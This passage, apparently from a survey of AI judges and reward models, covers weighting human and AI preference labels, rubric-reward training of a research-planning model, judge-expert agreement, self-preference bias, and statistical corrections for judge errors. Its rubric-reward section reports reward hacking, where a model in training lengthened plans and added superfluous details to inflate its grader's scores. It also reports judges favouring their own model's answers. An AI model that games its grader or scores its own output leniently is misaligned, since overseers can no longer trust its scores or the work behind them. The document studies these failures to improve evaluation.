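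Driss and colleagues trained three reward models, one on 45,000 human labels, one on 110,000 AI labels and one on both. The model trained on human labels alone best predicted held-out comparisons. Lee and colleagues had also found no benefit from combining the two kinds of label. Driss and colleagues then calculated how a small change in each training example's weight would affect the reward model's errors on a separate trusted set, adjusted the weights and trained again. With these weights, the combination did better than either source alone.

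One of their trusted sets, which covers science, maths and programming, comes closer to expert judgment than anything in the other preference comparisons. Some of its labels come from annotators with a relevant degree or experience in software, and others depend on whether a solution is mathematically correct. A reward model trained on all the Arena users' preferences had a loss of 0.663 on held-out pairs from this set, compared with $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ for a model that always scores both answers equally. Preferences from the general public were little help in predicting which technical answer was better. Weighting the same preferences for this purpose reduced the loss to 0.557.

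This also means that the standard for an AI judge depends on which people supplied the labels. A judge that matched Arena users perfectly would have evaluated the technical answers poorly.

The paper includes a theorem about consistent bias, for an idealised case where a linear model learns from a large biased source and a small correct set. The source labels are right on half of the possible inputs and off by a fixed small amount $\delta$ on the other half. If a developer trains on the source first and then fine-tunes on the correct set, the expected error stays above

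$$C\,\delta^2$$

however large the source becomes, where $C$ is a positive constant that depends on the size of the correct set. If the developer instead uses the correct set to choose which source examples to learn from, the error goes to zero. The proof assumes that the correct set is too small to learn the task from directly and that the developer can find the best possible selection. Language models are far more complicated, but the theorem does show that a short final round of training on expert labels need not remove a judge's bias.

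Driss and colleagues trained only reward models, so it remains to be seen whether people would prefer a chatbot trained with the weighted labels.

### Rubric scores as the reward

None of these judges worked from criteria written for a particular question. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, done at Meta, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used such criteria to train a model that plans research. They used the rubric score directly as the reward, without preference labels, and then had experts compare the model's plans.

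1. A language model read a published paper and extracted a research goal, a list of criteria and a short reference solution. A second model reduced the list to ten criteria.
2. Qwen3-30B, the model in training, saw only the goal and wrote eight plans for it.
3. A frozen copy of Qwen3-30B graded the plans using the criteria and the reference solution. A plan earned a criterion only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost.
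4. Training made the higher-scoring plans more likely.

One goal was to automatically improve the documentation of software tools so that language models could use the tools better. One of the criteria was that the method must determine automatically when to stop revising. The goal didn't mention this, so the plan's author had to think of it, while the grader only had to check for it.

No expert wrote any of the criteria, so the expert knowledge in the rubrics came from the papers. Experts who later reviewed the rubrics rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan.

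In the main test, 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared plans the model wrote before training with plans it wrote afterward. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison. The table shows how often they preferred the trained model's plan.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
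| Meets the requirements better | 77.1% |
| Tests its hypotheses more soundly | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The overall margin of error is 5.3 points, so the improvement is clearly real. It is moderate, with average scores rising from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. This result is stronger evidence than a higher rubric score would be, because a rubric score and an overall preference can rank the same answers differently, as they did for the attorneys in *JudgmentBench*.

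When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model for 31 goals and rejected it for two. This is about what chance would produce if each expert independently had a 70% probability of choosing the trained model for every goal. All three would then choose it for 34 goals and reject it for three. The experts may therefore have differed a good deal about which individual plans were better, although tied scores would also reduce the number of unanimous verdicts.

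### Judges that disagreed with the experts

The team also had three stronger language models compare the same pairs of plans. The table shows how often each model agreed with the expert majority, along with kappa.

| Judge | Same choice as the experts | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 0.08 |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 |

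The kappas have margins of error of about 0.2. The published figures imply that the expert majority favoured the trained model for about three quarters of the goals, so a judge that always chose the trained model would have agreed with the experts about as often as GPT-5 did. Taking a majority vote gave worse results than using GPT-5 alone.

On individual criteria, the judges were much stricter than the experts. Each judge agreed at least 89% of the time when most experts thought a plan failed a criterion, but the judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time when most experts thought the plan met it. The experts tended to count a criterion as met if the plan addressed it at all.

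The training reward came from the frozen Qwen copy, a weaker model than these three, and the experts still preferred the result. Strictness alone would have done little harm, because the training method compares the eight plans for a goal with each other rather than with a fixed standard. Many of the grader's random errors would also have cancelled out over thousands of goals.

The grader's consistent errors affected the plans that the model learned to write. In early experiments the plans grew much longer, since a longer plan has more chances to satisfy a criterion, and the team had to limit them to 750 words. The grader was also poor at recognising needless cost. During training it rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude Sonnet 4, which the team used as a check, rated them as less efficient. After about 120 steps, the two judges' overall scores began to diverge, and later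 plans contained superfluous details that may have wrongly raised the grader's scores. The team used the version from step 100, but the experts' low marks for feasibility show that some of the damage had already happened by then.

Goel and colleagues didn't train a second model on experts' own verdicts, so the 70% compares rubric training only with no further training. Collecting one expert comparison for each of the 6,872 goals in the machine-learning training set would take more than 5,000 hours, at 45 minutes each. Those labels would also cover only the plans that existed when the experts read them, whereas the AI grader could score new plans at every training step. If each of the 100 steps used 64 goals, it graded about 51,000 plans.

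Researchers could still learn from a smaller experiment in which experts and an AI judge with a rubric label the same few hundred pairs of plans. They could train one model on each set of labels and ask other experts to compare the models' outputs. If the model trained on the experts' labels did better, the researchers could check whether its advantage lay in qualities the rubric had left out, such as feasibility.

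The need for experts is clearest in the medical part of the project. The team trained another version of the model on goals from medical papers, and the three judges' combined rubric scores rose. But when the judges compared whole plans, Gemini chose the trained model's plan 69% of the time, GPT-5 61% and Claude 29%. A developer who relied on Claude would have concluded that the training had made the plans worse. No medical experts compared the plans, so we don't know which judge was right.

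## What a given level of agreement is worth in expert labels

Developers mostly use judges to estimate what share of a system's answers an expert would accept, or to find out which of two systems is better, both of which are simpler uses than training. Statistical theory shows how much a judge's errors distort these results and how many expert labels it takes to correct them.

### Correcting a pass rate

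Suppose a judge passes 90% of the answers that an expert would pass (its sensitivity) and fails 80% of those that an expert would fail (its specificity). If the expert would pass a share $p$ of a system's answers, the judge reports a pass rate of

$$0.9p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.7p$$

The judge gives a system with a true pass rate of 40% a score of 48%, and one with a true pass rate of 80% a score of 76%. It overrates systems that truly pass less than two thirds of the time and underrates those that pass more often. The true gap of 40 points between the two systems shrinks to 28, a factor of 0.7. This factor is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If J were 0, every system would get the same score.

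To undo the distortion, experts label a sample of answers, the developer estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from it, and then solves for $p$:

$$p = \frac{\text{reported rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If the judge passes 90 of 100 answers that experts consider good and 20 of 100 that they consider bad, a reported pass rate of 76% becomes 80% when corrected for these errors. The corrected rate has a margin of error of about 7 points, even if the judge has marked a million answers, because the error rates come from only 200 expert-labeled answers.

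Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested this correction on users' votes from Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the raw win rates were biased for all six chatbots, and the correction removed most of the bias. But the corrected 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

They also give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than 10 points. The judge in that example has a specificity of 70% and passes 30% of the answers, so the corrected pass rate is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. If the same judge passed half of the answers, their formula would require nearly 900 labels.

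This method can even give a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. If experts labelled 200 random answers from the system with the 80% pass rate, and the developer reported the share they passed, the margin of error would be 5.5 points instead of 7. Lee, Zeng and colleagues examined seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. For a system with a true pass rate of 50%, a judge that is equally good at recognising good and bad answers has to be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to beat the human labels alone.

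The correction uses the expert labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, so it wastes the information in how many answers the experts passed. But this also lets a developer reuse an old labelled set with a different share of good answers, as long as the judge passes bad answers and fails good ones at the same rates in the old and new sets.

### When the judge treats one system better

Error rates often differ between systems. Suppose the judge recognises 95% of one developer's good answers but only 90% of everyone else's. Two systems that both truly pass 70% of the time then appear at

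$$0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 72.5\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 69\%$$

Correcting both systems' results with the ordinary error rates makes the comparison worse, because dividing by 0.7 enlarges the false lead. The corrected figures are 75% and 70%. The developer needs separate expert labels for each system to find that they are equal.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used exam questions with known answers to measure how much a judge's error rates can differ between the systems it marks. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, Mistral's J was 0.09 for the Gemma answers and 0.38 for the Qwen answers, while the Gemma judge's J was 0.18 and 0.53. On maths questions, each judge's two values were much closer. In biology, the more difficult subject, applying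 the same correction to both systems ranked the wrong one first with high confidence. Both judges were less reliable on the Gemma answers, so a judge's preference for its own model family can't be the whole explanation.

Such a preference exists, as the MedQADE results suggested, but its size varies widely. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge one another's answers. For tasks that a program can check, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed criteria in its own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On instructions such as "use no commas", the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1.

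On programming problems, where the judge had to predict whether code would pass a test, GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 predicted about 97% of the test results correctly, so these errors were rare but heavily concentrated in its own code. When the researchers compared answers of similar difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in all but the easiest group. When GPT-5 judges its own faulty code, it may simply repeat the mistake it made when writing it.

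On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with a majority vote of five models and adjusted for the judge's general strictness. GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points too high out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points too high. The other ten judges ranged from 2.1 points too low to 2.6 too high. The two Llama models were less likely to overrate their own answers on a criterion than answers from unrelated models.

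The 10.9 points probably overstate Gemma's favouritism. As the first example showed, a judge with a low J overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones. Gemma, a small model, also gave GPT-5 12.5 points too few, and several unrelated judges overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3 to 5 points. That doesn't explain GPT-5's bonus, since most other judges underrated GPT-5. But the reference was a panel of models without GPT-5, and no physician checked whether the panel or GPT-5 was right.

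The effect on a ranking also depends on how the judge scores the competitors. GPT-5 overscored Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 2.0 points, so its scoring errors gave it an advantage of only 2.6 points over Claude. It underscored Gemma 3 27B by 2.6 points, which brought its advantage over Gemma to 7.3 points. Either advantage could change the order of closely matched systems.

Favouritism was stronger on criteria that describe faults, and on those about communication and emergency referrals. In the fever example, that would include the penalty for ibuprofen and the ten points for sending the baby to a doctor. Using a panel of judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Judges showed much more favouritism when they compared two answers side by side than when they used a rubric.

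DeShong and colleagues found that none of the AI judges scoring their dental hygiene coach met their criterion for favouring its own model family. Without expert labels, though, they couldn't tell a deserved high score from a biased one.

### How many expert labels a judge can replace

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same expert labels. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain how it works for pass rates.

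1. The judge marks a large number of answers from one system. Suppose it passes 76% of them.
2. Experts label a random sample from the same system, and the judge marks that sample too. Suppose that out of 100 answers the experts pass 79 and the judge passes 75.
3. The experts passed four points more than the judge, so the developer adds four points to the judge's 76% and reports 80%.

The same calculation can start from the experts' 79%. The judge passed 75% of the sample but 76% of all the answers, so the sample was probably slightly worse than average, and the developer raises 79% by one point. An unreliable judge is weak evidence that the sample was unusual, so a refined version called PPI++ applies only part of this adjustment:

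$$\hat{p} = \bar{y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\bar{s}_{\text{all}} - \bar{s}_{\text{sample}})$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the experts' pass rate, $\bar{s}$ is the judge's, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the developer estimates from the labelled sample. For the judge in this example, the best weight is about 0.61 and the estimate is 79.6%. If the judge's marks had no relation to the experts', the weight would be 0 and the developer would use the expert labels alone.

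With $n$ expert labels and $N$ judge marks, the best weight gives an estimate with a variance of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1 + n/N}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts'. Expert labels alone have a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. With unlimited judge marks, $n/N$ disappears, and $n$ expert labels do the work of

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

| Correlation between judge and expert | What 100 expert labels are worth | Labels needed to do the work of 1,000 |
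|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 119 | 840 |
| 0.6 | 156 | 640 |
| 0.8 | 278 | 360 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 190 |
| 0.95 | 1,026 | 98 |

For pass/fail marks, the correlation between judge and expert equals Cohen's kappa if both pass the same share of answers, and is higher than kappa otherwise. Kappas near 0.6, like those found in law and parts of medicine, therefore save roughly a third of the expert labels. Few of the judges in those studies reached the correlations needed for large savings.

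Even a judge as good as a second expert may save few expert labels. If two lawyers' marks correlate at 0.6, a judge exactly as good as one of them also correlates with the other at 0.6, and adding its marks makes 100 expert labels worth only 156. The formula treats the experts' labels as the truth, so disagreement among experts limits the savings as much as the judge's errors do.

The method works for scores as well as pass/fail marks. In two of the medical studies, the judges' scores for whole cases correlated at 0.54 and 0.78 with the physicians' or adjudicated scores. If these are ordinary linear correlations, 100 scored cases would be worth 141 in the first study and 255 in the second.

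The value of expert labels depends heavily on the method. For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity and a system that passes 80% of the time, 100 random expert labels are worth only 75 with the earlier correction, 135 with the simple version of prediction-powered inference, and 175 with PPI++. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the earlier correction.

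These figures assume that experts label a random sample of the system's answers, not just the interesting ones or those on which judges disagreed. They also assume that the items are independent, which criteria from the same case are not, and that the judge marks many more answers than the experts do. With 1,000 judge marks and 100 expert labels, a correlation of 0.6 makes the 100 labels worth 149, instead of the 156 they would be worth with unlimited judge marks. The correlation must also be measured on the system under test, because a judge can be much better at marking one system than another.

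The sample must also be large enough to estimate the weight. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the statistics package evalstats, cites evidence that prediction-powered inference can do worse than expert labels alone when there are very few labels. The package therefore requires at least 15. In about 3.7 million simulated tests of systems with no real difference, the corrected methods kept false positives at the intended rate, while ordinary tests on the judge's raw scores did not.

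Fifteen labels are enough to run the method but too few for a precise result. At a pass rate of 80% and a correlation of 0.6, the margin of error would still be about 16 points.

### Why savings shrink for the best systems

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no cleverer correction can avoid this problem. For pass/fail marks and a random labelled sample, no unbiased method can be more precise than PPI++ with the best weight, unless it uses further information about the individual questions. Their main theorem adds a condition about the judge. If it agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the system passes, then

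$$\rho^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and 100 expert labels are worth at most 200. The paper's subtitle states the result as "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data".

This is because a judge with this level of agreement makes at least as many errors as there are failures to find. Suppose experts pass 90 of a system's 100 answers, and the judge agrees with the experts on 90 of the 100. The judge's ten errors could be good answers it failed, bad answers it passed, or a mix of both.

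| What the judge does | What 100 expert labels are worth |
|---|---|
| Passes everything and misses all ten failures | 100 |
| Finds five failures and wrongly fails five good answers | 125 |
| Finds all ten failures and wrongly fails ten good answers | 180 |

All three judges have 90% agreement. Even for the third, which misses no failures, half of the alarms are false. As failures become rarer, the value of such a judge rises towards a limit of 200 expert labels.

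The same judge also becomes less useful as systems improve. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity makes 100 expert labels worth 189 for a system that passes 40% of the time, 175 at 80%, 145 at 90% and 125 at 95%. A developer who validated a judge on last year's chatbots can't assume it will save as many labels on this year's.

A rubric can get past the theorem's limit, because checking an answer against a criterion can be much easier than writing the answer. If the judge makes only a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many errors as the system has failures, the limit rises to $2/\varepsilon$. In *ClinConsensus*, physicians marked about half of the criteria as not met, and GPT-5.1 disagreed with them on about 22%. Those figures put the limit at more than four times the data. However, the shares of marks in that study imply a correlation of about 0.59 between the judge's marks and the physicians',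 so 100 physician marks supplemented by the judge's would be worth only about 153. For rubrics like these, the judge's accuracy is the main constraint until systems meet most of the criteria.

Savings on real benchmarks have also been modest. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible savings on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench. On MMLU, the best judges of 2024 more than doubled the value of the labels only when they judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 did not double the value for any of the six chatbots. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a firm verdict helped somewhat, slightly more than doubling the value for a model five points less accurate than the judge. In the earlier applications of prediction-powered inference that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

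### When rankings survive a poor judge

A judge that is wrong about many individual answers can still rank systems correctly, given enough answers. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same for every system, the rate it reports rises linearly with the true rate, so the order stays the same for any J above 0. The gaps between systems shrink, though. With a J of 0.7, a true difference of 4 points appears as 2.8, and the developer needs about twice as many answers to detect it. Marking extra answers takes little work when a language model does it, so a grader like the one in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* can rank models well despite errors on individual proofs.

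More answers don't help if the judge's error rates differ between systems, as when it favours its own answers. The ranking can reverse when the judge is weaker than the systems it ranks. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions, the judge answers 80 correctly, and the developer uses the judge's answers as the key. System A answers 85 questions correctly and system B answers 95, and both get the judge's 80 right. On the 20 questions that the judge gets wrong, a system scores only by making the same mistake. System A does so 15 times and scores 95, while system B does so five times and scores 85.

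Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens with yes/no questions when every system correctly answers all the questions that the judge answers correctly. On MMLU, they used Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were correct, to rank the ten best models on a public leaderboard. The order changed substantially but didn't fully reverse. A rubric that states the correct content protects against this particular failure.

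The agreement rate alone can't show whether a ranking is safe. With agreement of $r$, the judge could overrate one system by $1-r$ and underrate another by the same amount, so only true differences larger than

$$2(1-r)$$

are certain to appear in the right order. At 85% agreement, that is 30 points. To guarantee the order of two systems that differ by 2 points, agreement would have to exceed 99% for both. This is the worst case, and real judges usually do much better because their errors on different systems are similar. But a high rank correlation across a wide range of systems is weak evidence about the top few, where a bonus of 4 points can decide first place.

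Developers need expert labels for each system to find out whether the errors are similar. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference and its uncertainty. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a correction that lets the judge's error rates vary between groups of answers, which helps when the judge is good at some topics and poor at others.

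Comparing two systems on independent samples takes many expert labels. If each system passes about 80% of the time and a developer wants to know the difference to within 5 points, experts working without an AI judge would have to label about 490 answers from each system. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the experts' would reduce that to about 315. Having experts label both systems' answers to the same questions would usually reduce it further, because hard questions tend to lower both systems' scores.
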